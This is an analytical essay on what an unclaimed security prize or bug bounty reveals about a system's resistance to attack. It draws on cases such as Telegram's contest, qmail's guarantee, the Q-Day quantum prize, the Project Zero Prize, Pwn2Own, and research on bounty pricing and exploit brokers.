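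Jaws Technologies' contest was even harder because it also withheld the algorithm. Schneier wrote that "if no one wins the contest, it means nothing", which is nearly right for the entrants he had in mind, academics who find reverse-engineering tedious. He adds that the military is different, and mentions VENONA and PURPLE, the American efforts to break Soviet messages and a Japanese diplomatic cipher machine. Hiding the algorithm therefore discourages people who would publish a break, but does much less to stop an intelligence agency, which would not publish one.

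Telegram's first contest gave entrants far more to work with, but initially did not let them act as the server. That is an important omission, because encrypting messages between two phones is meant to stop the company, and anyone who has broken into it or pressured it, from reading them.

While that contest was running, in December 2013, a contributor to a Russian technology site read the published protocol and found a flaw in that place. When two phones agreed on a secret key, Telegram's server supplied a random number that both mixed into the result. A dishonest server could set up a separate key with each phone, then choose the numbers so that the two final keys matched. Users who compared their keys, as Telegram advised, would not have detected this. Telegram fixed the flaw and paid the finder $100,000, although he hadn't recovered the secret email address, as the main prize required.

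The opening months of the first contest therefore had an m of about zero for an attack by a dishonest server. The flaw surfaced only because the design was public and the company was willing to pay outside its own rules. The second contest let entrants play the server, so its lack of a winner, unlike the first contest's, is evidence about this kind of attacker. That evidence applies to the repaired protocol, not the one people were using in 2013.

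The Swiss Post test of early 2019 has a similar structure. Entrants attacked a running copy of the voting system from outside, and nobody got into the electronic ballot box. Researchers found a flaw in the verification part of the source code. The system shuffles encrypted votes to separate them from the voters, and has to produce a mathematical proof that no vote changed during the shuffle. Because of the flaw, whoever ran the shuffle could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed.

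Such a flaw is of little use to an outsider who can't reach the server. It matters if the operator is dishonest or somebody has already broken in, which are the situations the proof exists for. The rules of the intrusion test put entrants in neither position, so an entrant who knew exactly how to forge the proof would still have needed a separate way into the server to use it. The absence of a break-in was some evidence about the outer defences, but the flaw was in a defence meant to hold after those had failed.

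Anyone judging a challenge on a system with several layers of defence can check which layer an entrant would meet first. If that layer holds, the challenge has hardly tested the layers behind it. The prize is then about equally likely to go unclaimed whether or not those layers have a flaw, so the likelihood ratio for a flaw in them is close to 1.

### A valid report that the sponsor rejected

Even if the rules permit the attack in question, a claim succeeds only if the judge accepts it. Daniel Bernstein, who wrote the mail server program qmail, promised $500 in 1997 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in its latest version. He judged the claims himself. His terms excluded attacks that only overload a server, along with flaws in the operating system and other software outside qmail.

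In 2005 the security researcher Georgi Guninski reported that qmail could mishandle very large inputs on 64-bit machines with a lot of memory. The program stored some lengths as 32-bit numbers, which overflow at about four billion. Bernstein did not pay, arguing that nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each qmail process that receives mail, so the lengths could never get that large.

That was a claim about configuration, and it was reasonable for the process he named, which administrators normally ran under a strict memory limit. But in 2020 the security company Qualys found that the same error affected the qmail program that delivers mail to local users, which had no memory limit by default. Qualys built a working remote exploit for the Debian operating system's qmail package in its default configuration. It let an attacker run commands as any user except the administrator.

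Between those dates, the guarantee seemed to have a long unbroken record. In 2007 Lie and Satyanarayanan cited qmail and the typesetting program TeX as software widely considered secure "mainly because of the long period of time" it had survived without anyone finding a flaw. They used these examples to argue that a sponsor with little money could run a long challenge instead of offering a large prize. By then, the flaw that Qualys later exploited had been publicly reported for two years.

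Bernstein gave a technical reason for his decision, and a judge has to be able to turn down reports of problems that cannot arise in use, so the example does not show bad faith. But his ruling depended on how other people would install his program, and he didn't control that. In the formula, c was lower than it appeared, because a correct report could be rejected on the basis of an untested assumption.

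Because Bernstein did not accept Guninski's report, the prize still counted as unclaimed. An observer assessing the program, and not just the prize, should look for rejected reports and read the sponsor's reasons. If a rejection assumes that people configure the system a certain way, the observer should check whether they do. Sponsors could make this easier by publishing the reports they reject, but observers can often find them on security mailing lists, where their writers tend to post them.

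### A prize awarded for noise

Judges can also err in the other direction. Project Eleven, a company that sells tools for moving to cryptography that quantum computers cannot break, offered one bitcoin, called the Q-Day Prize, to whoever solved the largest problem with Shor's algorithm on a current quantum computer. That algorithm would let a large and reliable quantum computer recover the private keys that protect Bitcoin and much else. In April 2026 the company gave the prize, then worth about $77,000, to Giancarlo Lelli for recovering a 15-bit elliptic-curve key on IBM's publicly accessible hardware, compared with the 256-bit keys that Bitcoin uses.

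In elliptic-curve cryptography, a private key is a whole number. The matching public key is the result of adding a fixed starting point on the curve to itself that many times. Computing the private key from the public one is extremely slow for large keys. Computing the public key from the private one is quick, so anyone who guesses a private key can check the guess immediately on an ordinary computer.

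Lelli's program ran a quantum circuit many times, derived a candidate key from each run's output and checked the candidates against the public key. A correct key would pass this check whether it came from the quantum computation or from noise.

There are 32,767 nonzero 15-bit numbers, few enough for a laptop to try them all almost instantly. The curve in question allowed slightly fewer keys, 32,497, according to Jonas Schnelli, a former developer of Bitcoin's main software whose figures appear in U.Today's *First Quantum Hack in Crypto Is Here* (2026). Schnelli put the number of candidates tested at about 20,000. If every candidate was a random and independent guess, the chance that at least one was right is

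1 − (1 − 1/32,497)^20,000 = 0.46

If the guesses never repeated, the chance would be 20,000/32,497, or 62%. Schnelli called it 50%, "like flipping a coin".

A correct key is therefore weak evidence that the quantum computer did anything. Even a machine that always found the key would produce that result only 1/0.46, or 2.2, times as often as pure noise. An observer who thought there was a 10% chance that the machine had contributed should raise that to about 19%. These figures assume a single attempt. Somebody who was free to repeat the whole experiment would find the key by luck within three attempts 84% of the time, and could then report the successful one.

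The programmer Yuval Adam replaced the quantum steps in Lelli's code with random numbers from a source built into the Linux operating system and left most of the code unchanged. His version recovered the key in a comparable number of attempts, according to Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator*. Schnelli said he had reproduced the result in roughly 20 lines of code.

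Protos also quotes Lelli's own documentation, which stated that noise alone can recover the key "with high probability" when the number of runs is much larger than the number of keys. The article slightly overstates this by treating it as a concession of the whole point, because for the 15-bit key there were fewer runs than keys. Noise still had close to an even chance of recovering that key, which is a serious problem for the result.

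A few matching results show that the submission gave no reason to think the quantum computer contributed anything, but they don't prove that it contributed nothing. Repeating the experiment could have provided such a reason. Noise would find the key in five attempts out of five only about 2% of the time, so five successes in a row would have been hard to attribute to luck. A larger key would also have helped. With 20,000 guesses, the chance of a random hit falls below 1% at 21 bits and is around 2 in 10^73 at 256 bits.

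### Why the judges missed it

The organisers had been warned about the problem. In *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*, Gidney (2026) says that they invited him to enter in May 2025. Their email promised to award the prize only for legitimate use of a quantum computer, and ruled out tricks like the one in his joke paper. In that paper he claimed to have factored every number up to 255 with a quantum computer, then revealed that a random number generator did it just as fast. He declined and warned that luck would far outweigh any real contribution from the hardware. He predicted that the winner would be whoever best disguised how they had made themselves lucky.

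His reason is that current quantum computers make roughly one error per thousand gates (elementary operations), while breaking a key of practical size takes billions of gates. The only known way to run that many gates reliably is quantum error correction, which is still in development. Entrants would have to run circuits without it, and as keys get longer, the resources and difficulties involved grow in a completely different way than they do for error-corrected circuits. If he is right, the contest would have been a poor match for the real attack even with perfect judging.

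The previous public record, which Gidney says has the same problem, illustrates the point about errors. *Breaking a 6-Bit Elliptic Curve Key using IBM’s 133-Qubit Quantum Computer* uses a circuit more than 340,000 layers deep. Even with only one gate per layer and one error per thousand gates, a single run would contain about 340 errors. The experimenter found the right key among the top 100 results, but only 64 keys were possible, and a hundred random guesses would have a 79% chance of including it. The write-up also ranks the correct result joint fifth, which is less likely to be luck, though how much less depends on how many results shared that rank.

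The winning entry for the Q-Day Prize used a trick that the rules prohibited. The prize had three judges, whom one of the organisers described as independent physics experts working from a predefined rubric. Inspecting the code would not have been enough to catch the trick, because Gidney looked at Lelli's circuit himself and found its construction valid. Lelli may well have believed in his result, since a correct circuit had produced the expected answer, though for the wrong reason.

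A control run, with the quantum computer's output replaced by random numbers, would have exposed the problem. If the key still comes out at the same rate, the quantum computer is not responsible for finding it. Gidney writes that competent experimentalists check that something works when it should and also "that it breaks when it should break". The judges could have run this control before the award. Adam ran it within hours of the announcement, using public code and an ordinary computer.

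According to Gidney, the organiser argued that the submission had followed the rules and still showed progress, because it demonstrated this class of attack on public hardware at 512 times the previous scale. Gidney replied that if the rules accepted this submission, "the rules were written wrong". He also argued that the program would have given the same result in 1996, when quantum computers barely existed, so it cannot measure their progress. The figure of 512 is used because there are 512 times as many possible keys at 15 bits as at 6. This ratio measures how much harder the key became to guess, but is a poor guide to how much better the hardware had to be.

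Project Eleven's chief executive, Alex Pruden, later conceded part of the criticism. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Quantum Alarm Backfires* quotes him as writing that small factoring problems are "a very imperfect yardstick" for the date when quantum computers will break real keys, and then asking what a better one would be. He still defended the aim of giving cryptographers and Bitcoin developers firmer evidence about a threat that many quantum researchers think is approaching quickly. On 26 April, a day after publishing his criticism, Gidney added that the organisers had accepted it, and that he too wanted open benchmarks but had no good idea for one.

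Protos points out that Project Eleven has an interest in the outcome. The company designed the prize, picked the judges, made the award and announced it as the largest public attack of its kind, while selling protection against such attacks. The usual conflict is the opposite, since a vendor testing its own product would rather nobody won. An observer should work out which result the sponsor would prefer and check that result more carefully, by looking for rejected claims if the sponsor is testing its own product, or for a control if it sells a remedy.

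Lie and Satyanarayanan describe another way a correct judgment can mislead. In their scheme, the vendor pays the certifying body a fee smaller than the reward. A dishonest vendor could plant a hidden weakness, tell a friend about it, and split the reward after the friend reports it. The break would be real, but it would be evidence of fraud, not of how hard the system was to attack. Lie and Satyanarayanan propose limiting this by identifying vendors and letting them sponsor large rewards only after they have a record of strong products.

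### Letting a program judge

Some challenges avoid disputes by having a program check each entry. *The Elliptic-Curve Discrete Logarithm Problem (ECDLP)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a task of this kind that Epoch AI sets for AI models. A model receives a curve, a starting point and a public key, and has to find the private key. The checking program computes a public key from the model's answer and compares it with the one the model was given. Like the check in Lelli's program, this shows whether an answer is right but not how anyone found it.

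Epoch AI, by contrast, chose an instance meant to be too hard for guessing and stated in advance how a correct answer could still be misleading. A model might brute-force the key in the time allowed, or the chosen curve might have unexpected structure that makes the problem easier than intended. Because Epoch AI named these possibilities beforehand, a judge has specific things to check if a model succeeds.

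Another contest measures progress towards a quantum attack without asking anyone to run one. In March 2026 Google's quantum researchers published an estimate of the resources needed to break elliptic-curve keys. They kept their circuit private but released a program that could check other people's circuits and calculate the resources they need. The company Eigen Labs used it to launch ECDSA.Fail on 30 May, an open challenge to design a circuit that performs a key operation in the attack with fewer resources. Better entries have lower scores, calculated by multiplying the number of logical qubits, which serve as working memory, by the number of Toffoli gates, which account for much of the running time.

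The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) reports that more than 100 people contributed, and that the best score fell by 86% in about two months, from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion. The circuit behind that score uses 1,151 logical qubits and 1.30 million Toffoli gates. The checker examines the circuit's design and no quantum computer has to run it, so random output from a noisy machine can't improve the score.

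The challenge also differs from the real attack. The researchers stress that their circuits leave out physical error correction and are not a full implementation of Shor's algorithm. Their score is less than half of Google's published figure, but they do not claim to have formally beaten Google's circuit, because the two teams counted resources under different conventions. Eli Ben-Sasson, whose company StarkWare took part, was less cautious. He told The Block that every existing estimate of when quantum computers will break these keys now has to come down. Whether that is right depends on how much of the attack's total resource use comes from the operation that the contest scored, and on whether the hardware can supply that many reliable qubits, neither of which the checker measures.

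## Checking that the prize was worth trying for and worth claiming

A prize can go unclaimed because nobody who could win it thought it worth the effort, or because somebody succeeded and had a better use for the result. The first possibility lowers t, the chance that a capable person seriously tries, and the second lowers c, the chance that a success becomes an accepted public claim. To estimate either, an observer has to consider the offer from the entrant's point of view.

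### The entrant's calculation

Someone who cares only about money should enter if

prize × chance of succeeding × chance of being first × chance of being paid > hours of work × value of an hour

where each chance assumes that the previous step has happened. Schneier did a simpler version of this sum in 1998, valuing a competent cryptanalyst's time at a conservative $125 an hour. At that rate a $10,000 prize pays for 80 hours, which he thought was not enough to dig through the code. A $100,000 prize pays for 800 hours and "might be worth a look". A $1 million prize pays for 8,000 hours, or about four years of work, and "starts to become interesting".

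Those figures hold only if the entrant is certain to collect the prize. Suppose an entrant has a 25% chance of succeeding, a 70% chance of being first and an 80% chance of being paid. Multiplying these gives a 14% chance of collecting, so the $10,000 prize is worth $1,400 to that entrant and justifies 11 hours of work. The $100,000 prize justifies 112 hours. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so the same hour now costs about $250 and each prize justifies half as many hours. A specialist in phone exploits can probably charge more than $250 an hour.

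Each entrant's chance of being first falls as more people enter, so a large crowd is less useful than it looks. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* models this and finds that even an unlimited crowd may miss a flaw, unless some members have no costs or enjoy the work for its own sake. A larger pool of potential entrants can even make discovery less likely.

Suppose, for example, that finding a flaw takes $5,000 worth of work, that anyone who does the work finds it, and that a $10,000 prize goes to one finder at random. If only two people can enter, both can search and break even on average. If thousands can enter and all of them do, all but one lose $5,000, so most will stay out. Because they can't coordinate, each enters with a small probability, at which entering breaks even on average. An average of 1.6 people then search, and there is a 20% chance that nobody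 does.

### What to do with a success

Someone who has found a working attack can claim the prize, sell the attack, save it for a better offer, use it or say nothing. Only some of these choices hide the success. Ozment points out that a tester can collect the reward and then sell the same flaw, truthfully telling buyers that it has been reported but not yet repaired. That is bad for users, but it doesn't affect c, because the sponsor has received the claim. A sale does affect c if the buyer wants the flaw to stay unrepaired.

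Fear of being sued also keeps people from reporting flaws. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, cite a survey of 1,698 leading researchers on the bounty platform HackerOne, nearly a quarter of whom had withheld a flaw because the affected company had no policy protecting people who report one. A published challenge removes most of that worry if its terms promise not to prosecute entrants.

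The temptation to sell or steal depends on what the system protects. As Sridhar and Ng discuss, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, questioned the common assumption that bounty hunters would never commit crimes. Stolen social media passwords sell for little, so someone who finds a flaw that exposes them earns more by reporting it, but a flaw that exposes bank accounts is easy to turn into money. In Sridhar and Ng's data, companies in finance, retail and healthcare received fewer valid reports than others, although the differences were not statistically significant at the 5% level. If the pattern is real, an unclaimed prize from a bank is weaker evidence that an attack is impractical than one of the same size from a social network.

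### The Project Zero Prize

In September 2016 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, opened a six-month contest for attacks on Android phones. It offered $200,000 to the first entrant who could run code remotely on several Android devices knowing only their phone numbers and email addresses (Silvanovich, 2016). The second winner would get $100,000 and any others at least $50,000. The targets were up-to-date Nexus 6P and Nexus 5X phones. SecurityWeek reported that an attack could require the phone's owner to do no more than open an email in Gmail or a text message in Messenger.

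An attack like this usually needs an exploit chain, which uses several flaws in sequence. This contest asked entrants to report each flaw as they found it, whereas other contests let them assemble a chain in private and submit it whole. Only the first person to report a flaw could use it in an entry. A flaw that wasn't part of a winning chain could still earn a payment from Google's ordinary Android bounty. Silvanovich hoped that the number of submissions would show how available such exploits were. "If there are no submissions, we learn something," she wrote, but she conceded that a contest can't reproduce the market for flaws.

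Nobody submitted a valid entry, or even a single valid flaw. Silvanovich reported afterwards that the team received only spam and submissions that looked nothing like an entry, although some people had said they were working on one. She suspected three causes. First, attacks that need no action from the phone's owner are rare, since most Android exploit chains start with the owner clicking a link, so six months or $200,000 may not have been enough to produce one. Second, some participants had found flaws but saved them for other contests, which offered less money but allowed attacks that relied on user interaction. Third, the prize may have been too low for such a difficult attack.

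The second cause surprised the organisers, who had expected people to report flaws early for fear that someone else would report them first. But saving a flaw for another contest can pay more on average, even if that contest's prize is smaller. Suppose someone has found one flaw and sees a 5% chance of completing the chain in time. Reporting it is worth 5% of $200,000, or $10,000, plus perhaps $5,000 from the ordinary bounty if they never complete the chain. Keeping it for a contest that pays $50,000 for an easier attack, with an even chance of winning, is worth $25,000. (All these figures except the $200,000 are invented.) The finder can't do both, because Google will fix the flaw once it is reported.

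TechCentral.ie's *Google's Android hacking contest fails to attract exploits* (2017) quotes readers of the original announcement who said that other buyers would pay more than Google's $200,000 prize. The exploit broker Zerodium, which resells attacks to customers including law enforcement and intelligence agencies, was also offering $200,000 for remote attacks on Android, and it accepted attacks that relied on user interaction. Zuk Avraham, founder of the phone security company Zimperium, said that attacks needing no interaction were worth much more than $200,000. However, Threatpost noted that Google's prize matched the top payout in Apple's bounty at the time.

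TechTarget's *Google's Project Zero Prize uncovers zero Android remote exploits* quotes two people in the industry who disagreed about whether the prize was large enough. Tod Beardsley of the security company Rapid7 did not think it was necessarily too small. He estimated that the number of people able to write Android exploits was in the low hundreds at best, and said that virtually all of them already had relationships with established bounty programmes. If they cared only about money, he argued, they would all be working for criminals or governments. Casey Ellis, who founded the bounty company Bugcrowd, thought $200,000 seemed reasonable in the abstract but said that "it clearly wasn't enough". He thought that people who could be tempted by such a sum almost certainly knew of suitable flaws already, so he took the lack of entries as some indication of what those flaws were worth to attackers.

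Beardsley's explanation implies a low t, which more money might not raise by much. Ellis's implies a low c at this price, which a bigger prize would raise. The contest's result doesn't show which is right, and Ellis's "clearly" goes too far, because the prize would also have gone unclaimed if nobody had managed to build a full chain in six months. His confidence that somebody had one comes from general experience of software, though there was some support for it. In 2015 Zimperium's researchers had found a flaw in Stagefright, an Android media library, that an attacker could exploit just by sending a multimedia message. An attack of the feared kind had therefore been practical only a year before the contest, although Google had since closed that route by stopping its messaging apps from fetching such messages automatically.

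The contest also received no reports at all. According to TechCentral.ie, Android's monthly security bulletins listed plenty of flaws that let an attacker who already has a foothold gain wider control of the phone, and a chain needs one of these as well. The contest's failure to attract even this common kind of flaw is a reason to set the detection probability low, although a finished chain would have been more tempting to submit than one part of it. With a t of 0.5, an f of 0.3, an m of 1 and a c of 0.6, d is 0.09 and the likelihood ratio is 1.1. An observer who started at 50% should end at about 48%.

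### Chrome before and after 2012

A contest that ran once can't show what a better offer would have produced. Google's Chrome browser provides a rough comparison, because it went through several rounds of Pwn2Own, an annual hacking contest, before anyone exploited it in March 2012. Dark Reading's *Google Chrome Falls Twice In Hacking Contest* called this the first Chrome exploit at the contest in three years.

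The winners came from VUPEN, a French company that sold exploits. Its head, Chaouki Bekrar, said in Datamation's *Google Chrome the First Browser Hacked at Pwn2Own 2012* (2012) that the team had seen "a lot of headlines that no one could hack Chrome" and wanted Chrome to be the first browser hacked. Netimperative reported that the attack took six weeks to develop and five minutes to run. At Schneier's rate, six 40-hour weeks of one person's work cost $30,000. Chrome could therefore have survived the earlier contests even if a skilled team could have built an attack in six weeks once it decided to.

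In the same week, Google ran its own contest, Pwnium, which offered up to $1 million in total and $60,000 for a full Chrome exploit. Sergey Glazunov, a Russian student, won $60,000. At a second Pwnium that October, Google paid another $60,000 to an entrant known as Pinkie Pie (Chromium Blog, 2012).

Other things had changed besides the money. Softpedia's *Google put out patches for the exploits it was informed about* reports that Pwn2Own's organisers had relaxed their rules to let entrants use flaws in the Flash player that came with Chrome. That can't explain the two $60,000 awards, since both winners used only flaws in Chrome itself. But the headlines had given VUPEN a motive unrelated to the prize, and the browser had changed between contests. The comparison shows that Chrome's earlier record was a poor guide to whether a determined team could break it, but not how much of the difference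 was due to the money.

VUPEN's case also shows how a sponsor's terms affect c. The company refused to disclose its exploit and said it would sell the information to the highest bidder. Softpedia gives this as a main reason Google stopped sponsoring Pwn2Own and set up Pwnium. If a contest requires full disclosure, a company that sells undisclosed exploits has good reason not to enter, and the public may never learn that it could have won.

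Bekrar still called Chrome one of the most secure browsers available. The earlier contests may have correctly shown that Chrome was harder to break than its rivals, but headline writers could not reasonably have claimed more than that.

A year later, entrants hacked Internet Explorer, Chrome and Firefox on the first day of Pwn2Own, and they claimed at least $420,000 of the $560,000 on offer. Google's Chrome OS survived that year's Pwnium (TechSpot, *All browsers fall at Pwn2Own but Chrome OS survives Pwnium*, 2013). Skilled people were evidently willing to use valuable exploits for prize money that week, so Chrome OS's survival is somewhat better evidence than Chrome's survival in earlier years.

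### How reports respond to price

Economists measure the response to price as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. If doubling rewards raises the number of reports by 20%, the elasticity is 0.2.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies what happened after Google raised the rewards in the bounty for its main online services in July 2024. The maximum reward for flaws in the most sensitive domains, which Google calls Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. The researchers, most of them at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, counting distinct confirmed vulnerabilities and excluding those from special events and grants.

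| | Before | After | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 flaws per month | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 |
| Average paid for a Tier 0 flaw | $7,417 | $16,626 | |
| Flaws in exceptionally good reports, per month | 1.50 | 5.66 | 2.16 |

The elasticity for all flaws together was only 0.21, although Google still received about 13 more flaws a month. The additional high-value flaws came from previous participants, who turned to harder targets, and from a few very productive newcomers. The total number of newcomers hardly changed.

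These estimates are rough. The Tier 0 rates amount to about six flaws before the change and 20 after it, and the 95% confidence interval for that elasticity runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, which may also have drawn attention. When Wang and colleagues excluded all cloud flaws, the overall increase disappeared but the increase in Tier 0 flaws remained. They had no data on how many flaws there were to find in each period.

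If the supply of flaws was similar under both rewards, many flaws went unreported under the old one. At the old rate of reports, Google had a 37% chance of receiving no Tier 0 report in any three months, compared with less than one in 10,000 at the new rate. Before July 2024, three months without a report would therefore have been weak evidence that such flaws were scarce, but afterward it would have been strong evidence.

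Sridhar and Ng examined HackerOne's records from 2014 to 2020, using statistical methods meant to separate the effect of bounty size from other differences between companies. The median elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2, so doubling a bounty would bring in only 10% to 20% more valid reports. They conclude that money is not the main motive for most researchers and that companies with small budgets can still benefit from a bounty.

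This agrees with Google's figure for all flaws. But Sridhar and Ng could not account for each flaw's severity, and an unclaimed prize usually concerns the most severe kind, for which Google's data show a much stronger response. The low elasticity Sridhar and Ng found therefore does not prove that a larger prize would have made no difference.

### Motives other than money

Wang and colleagues suggest that participants are either incidental researchers or professionals. Incidental researchers come across a flaw at work or pursue bounties as a hobby, and once the reward makes writing a report worthwhile, more money hardly affects them. Professionals look for flaws to earn income and choose targets accordingly.

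Even professionals are motivated by more than money. Sridhar and Ng list standing among other hackers, attention from employers, and the consulting work that a few well-known finders attract. They report that a company hears from many more researchers once it starts publishing the flaws found in its systems. Curiosity can be enough to draw people to a famous target, as when volunteers took up a 2014 challenge to exploit the Heartbleed flaw and succeeded within hours. Some AI bounties impose confidentiality terms, which take away much of the reputational reward.

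These motives either make winning worth more to the entrant or reduce the cost of an hour's work. Someone who enjoys the work so much that an hour costs them only $25 will spend up to 400 hours for a guaranteed $10,000, five times as long as Schneier's cryptanalyst. A small prize on a famous, well-documented system can therefore have a high t, while a much larger prize on an obscure product that takes months of tedious reverse-engineering has a low t. An observer can check whether researchers were already studying similar systems without being paid.

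Eric Michael Cordian went further in another reply, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, arguing that contests achieve nothing without existing academic interest in the problem. He added that a company wants to know what current tools can do to its product but has almost no interest in paying for new research that would destroy it, so it keeps prizes small enough to sample only existing skill. An unclaimed prize of that size suggests that no well-known method works, but it is much weaker evidence about methods that someone would have to invent.

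### What other buyers pay

According to Wang and colleagues, brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounties do, but for a much narrower range of flaws. Tech Monitor reports that brokers such as Zerodium claim to pay large sums, sometimes millions of dollars, for rare flaws, especially ones that can be exploited without the user's involvement. Google's $101,010 looks small in comparison, but it is for flaws in online services, and the highest broker prices are usually for flaws in phones.

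Advertised prices can be far above what sellers receive. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) cites a US Department of Justice case involving a seller named Williams. The broker Operation Zero had advertised prices of up to $20 million, but the exploits sold for about $162,000 each, less than the first prize in the Project Zero contest. Ellis is right to warn that a broker's price list is "not a transaction record", although one case can't establish a going rate and the $20 million was presumably for something rarer. He also reports that former brokers describe commissions of about 15% to 17%.

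Sellers have trouble finding a buyer. In the 2005 talk *Vulnerability markets*, Böhme described the market as "neither structured nor liquid". A flaw can also lose almost all its value overnight if somebody else reports it. Suppose a broker advertises $1 million, the finder has a 30% chance of completing a sale at that price, and the commission is 15%. The offer is then worth $255,000 on average, before allowing for legal risk or ethical qualms, and a reliable $200,000 prize might well compete with it.

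Criminals also buy exploits. *Economic factors of vulnerability trade and exploitation* (2017), a study of one underground market, found that exploit prices there were similar to or higher than those in legitimate markets.

Vendors are unlikely to outbid everyone else. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* argues that very large bounties would tempt developers and testers to stop building and repairing software and hunt for flaws instead. So c will often be low for attacks that governments want to buy, and raising a prize from $50,000 to $100,000 may do little to raise it.

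### Does an unclaimed reward put a floor under the cost?

Schechter claimed that if a standing reward goes unclaimed, the system must cost at least that much to break. *A Comparison of Market Approaches to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Böhme, 2006) considers such challenges alongside brokers, insurance and tradable contracts on security events. Schechter's claim would be very useful if it held, because a lack of reports would then give a minimum cost of attack in dollars. But it depends on several premises, and each one that fails weakens the conclusion in a different way.

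People who could find a flaw for less than the reward have to know that they could, as well as hear of the reward and be free to claim it. Schechter argues that anyone who "believes" they can find a flaw for less than the reward will do so, so the floor applies to what people expect an attack to cost. People who read headlines claiming that nobody can hack Chrome may expect an attack to be expensive when it would take six weeks.

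Finders must also expect to receive the whole reward. With a 70% chance of being first and an 80% chance of then being paid, a $200,000 reward is worth $112,000 to someone certain of finding a flaw, so the floor drops to that amount. It drops further if entrants dislike risk. Ozment assumed that they don't because there was no evidence either way, but an individual who might work for months without pay has reason to be cautious. He did recognise that newcomers must also spend effort learning the product.

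The most damaging failure, which Ozment concedes, occurs when a flaw is worth more to someone else than the reward. If a flaw costs $50,000 to find and sells for $1 million, a $200,000 reward can stand unclaimed indefinitely, even though finding the flaw costs a quarter of the minimum the reward seemed to set. Buyers pay according to what the flaw is worth to them, which may have little to do with how hard it was to find.

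Schechter and Ozment partly answer this. Once several people know about a flaw, any of them can increase their profit by reporting it anonymously for the reward, so widely known flaws should reach the developer. Their argument doesn't cover a flaw sold exclusively to one buyer, or one that its finder is using.

The claim also holds only if enough time has passed, and only until the developer changes the software. An unclaimed prize therefore supports a narrower claim than Schechter's. It shows that, during the offer, no flaw covered by the rules was found by anyone who knew about the offer, thought the search worthwhile and had no better use for a flaw. That may be close to the original claim for a minor product whose flaws have no criminal or government buyers, but it is much weaker for a phone operating system.

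A claimed reward provides firmer information than an unclaimed one. It shows that at least one person found a flaw and was willing to hand it over for that sum, which Schechter treats as an upper limit on the cost. That limit may be too low, because a researcher who works for fun or recognition may accept less than the work cost, and might refuse to sell to a criminal at any price.

Suppose an unclaimed reward does show that a system costs at least that much to break. Schechter suggests that a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, provided the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Software attacks can often be reused, so Ozment compares the reward with the total value that the product protects across all its customers. For any widely used product, that total will almost certainly be larger than the reward. Ozment replies that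 attackers find it hard to turn access into money, and that the reward is mainly useful for comparing products.

### When the system holds its own prize

Some people argue that a system protecting large sums needs no separate prize, because anyone who could break it would take the money. Bitcoin is the usual example. Early miners received 50 coins at a time, and many of those coins are still locked to public keys that anyone can read. A person who could calculate the private key from the public one could spend them. At the price when Project Eleven awarded its quantum prize, about $77,000 a coin, 50 coins are worth about $3.85 million.

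This has advantages as a challenge because there is no closing date, no sponsor who might refuse to pay and no dispute over the rules. It also attracts thieves, who might ignore an official prize. If they could break a full-sized key for much less than $3.85 million, some of them would presumably have tried. Nobody is known to have done so, which is evidence against a cheap attack of that kind.

But "nobody is known to have done so" depends on observers recognising a theft. When old coins move, the owner may have returned after years away, or someone may have found the key on a discarded computer. A break of the underlying mathematics would look the same to them unless it happened repeatedly. In the detection formula, c may therefore be low even though the thief has collected the prize.

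The reward is also smaller than the full value of the coins. If the public realised that someone could break keys at will, the price would collapse, so a careful thief would take a little at a time from owners who were unlikely to notice. An intelligence agency might take nothing, because it would value the ability to read or forge other people's messages more than the money.

If the only prize is money that has to be stolen, a researcher who finds an attack but won't steal has nothing to claim, and may publish for the credit instead. The absence of thefts and an unclaimed bounty are therefore evidence about partly different groups of people, and together they are better evidence than either alone.

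The argument also covers only attacks that lead to the money. Unspent old coins are some evidence that private keys are hard to calculate, but very little evidence that an exchange holding customers' coins is secure, because a thief might trick an employee or exploit an ordinary software flaw. Most other systems have an even weaker link to money. A voting server, for example, contains nothing to spend, so an attacker who gets into it has to find someone who will pay for the result.

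## Estimating how much skilled effort went into the search

A prize may attract capable people who spend only a few days on it. The amount of distinct, skilled work largely determines f, the chance that people able to carry out the attack succeed in time. Sponsors rarely know that amount, and they tend to publish what their servers log automatically, mostly visits and attempts.

The counts can differ widely, as in OpenHack III, a 17-day contest that the trade magazine eWeek ran in January 2001. Entrants tried to break into a group of protected servers. According to the press release that Smith posted on Linux.com, an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 hackers made more than 5.25 million attempts. But Dyck (2001), in *Openhack III Bowed But Not Broken*, reported in the first week that 50 to 100 people at a time were logged in to the shell server, where entrants had ordinary user accounts. Much of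 the other early traffic was denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server and could not achieve any of the contest's four goals.

If 75 people were logged in around the clock for 17 days, they were connected for a total of about 30,600 hours. If 2% of those hours came from people able to attack the kernel, the core of the operating system, and such an attack takes 1,000 hours on average, the contest received about 600 relevant hours and f is 0.46. Crediting each of 200,000 hackers with one skilled hour would give an f of practically 1. The 2% and the 1,000 hours are invented, but the two estimates would differ widely for any plausible values.

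### Records worth asking for

| Record | What it helps to estimate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | Whether capable people seriously tried | Registrations include people who gave up within minutes |
| Hours | The chance of success in the time available | Connection time includes idle time, and entrants repeat each other's work |
| Skills | How many of those hours count towards the feared attack | Success against websites says little about skill with phones |
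| Methods tried | How much of the work was distinct, and what nobody tried | Entrants may keep their best ideas to themselves |
| Partial successes | Which defences the entrants reached and tested | The sponsor may not notice them |

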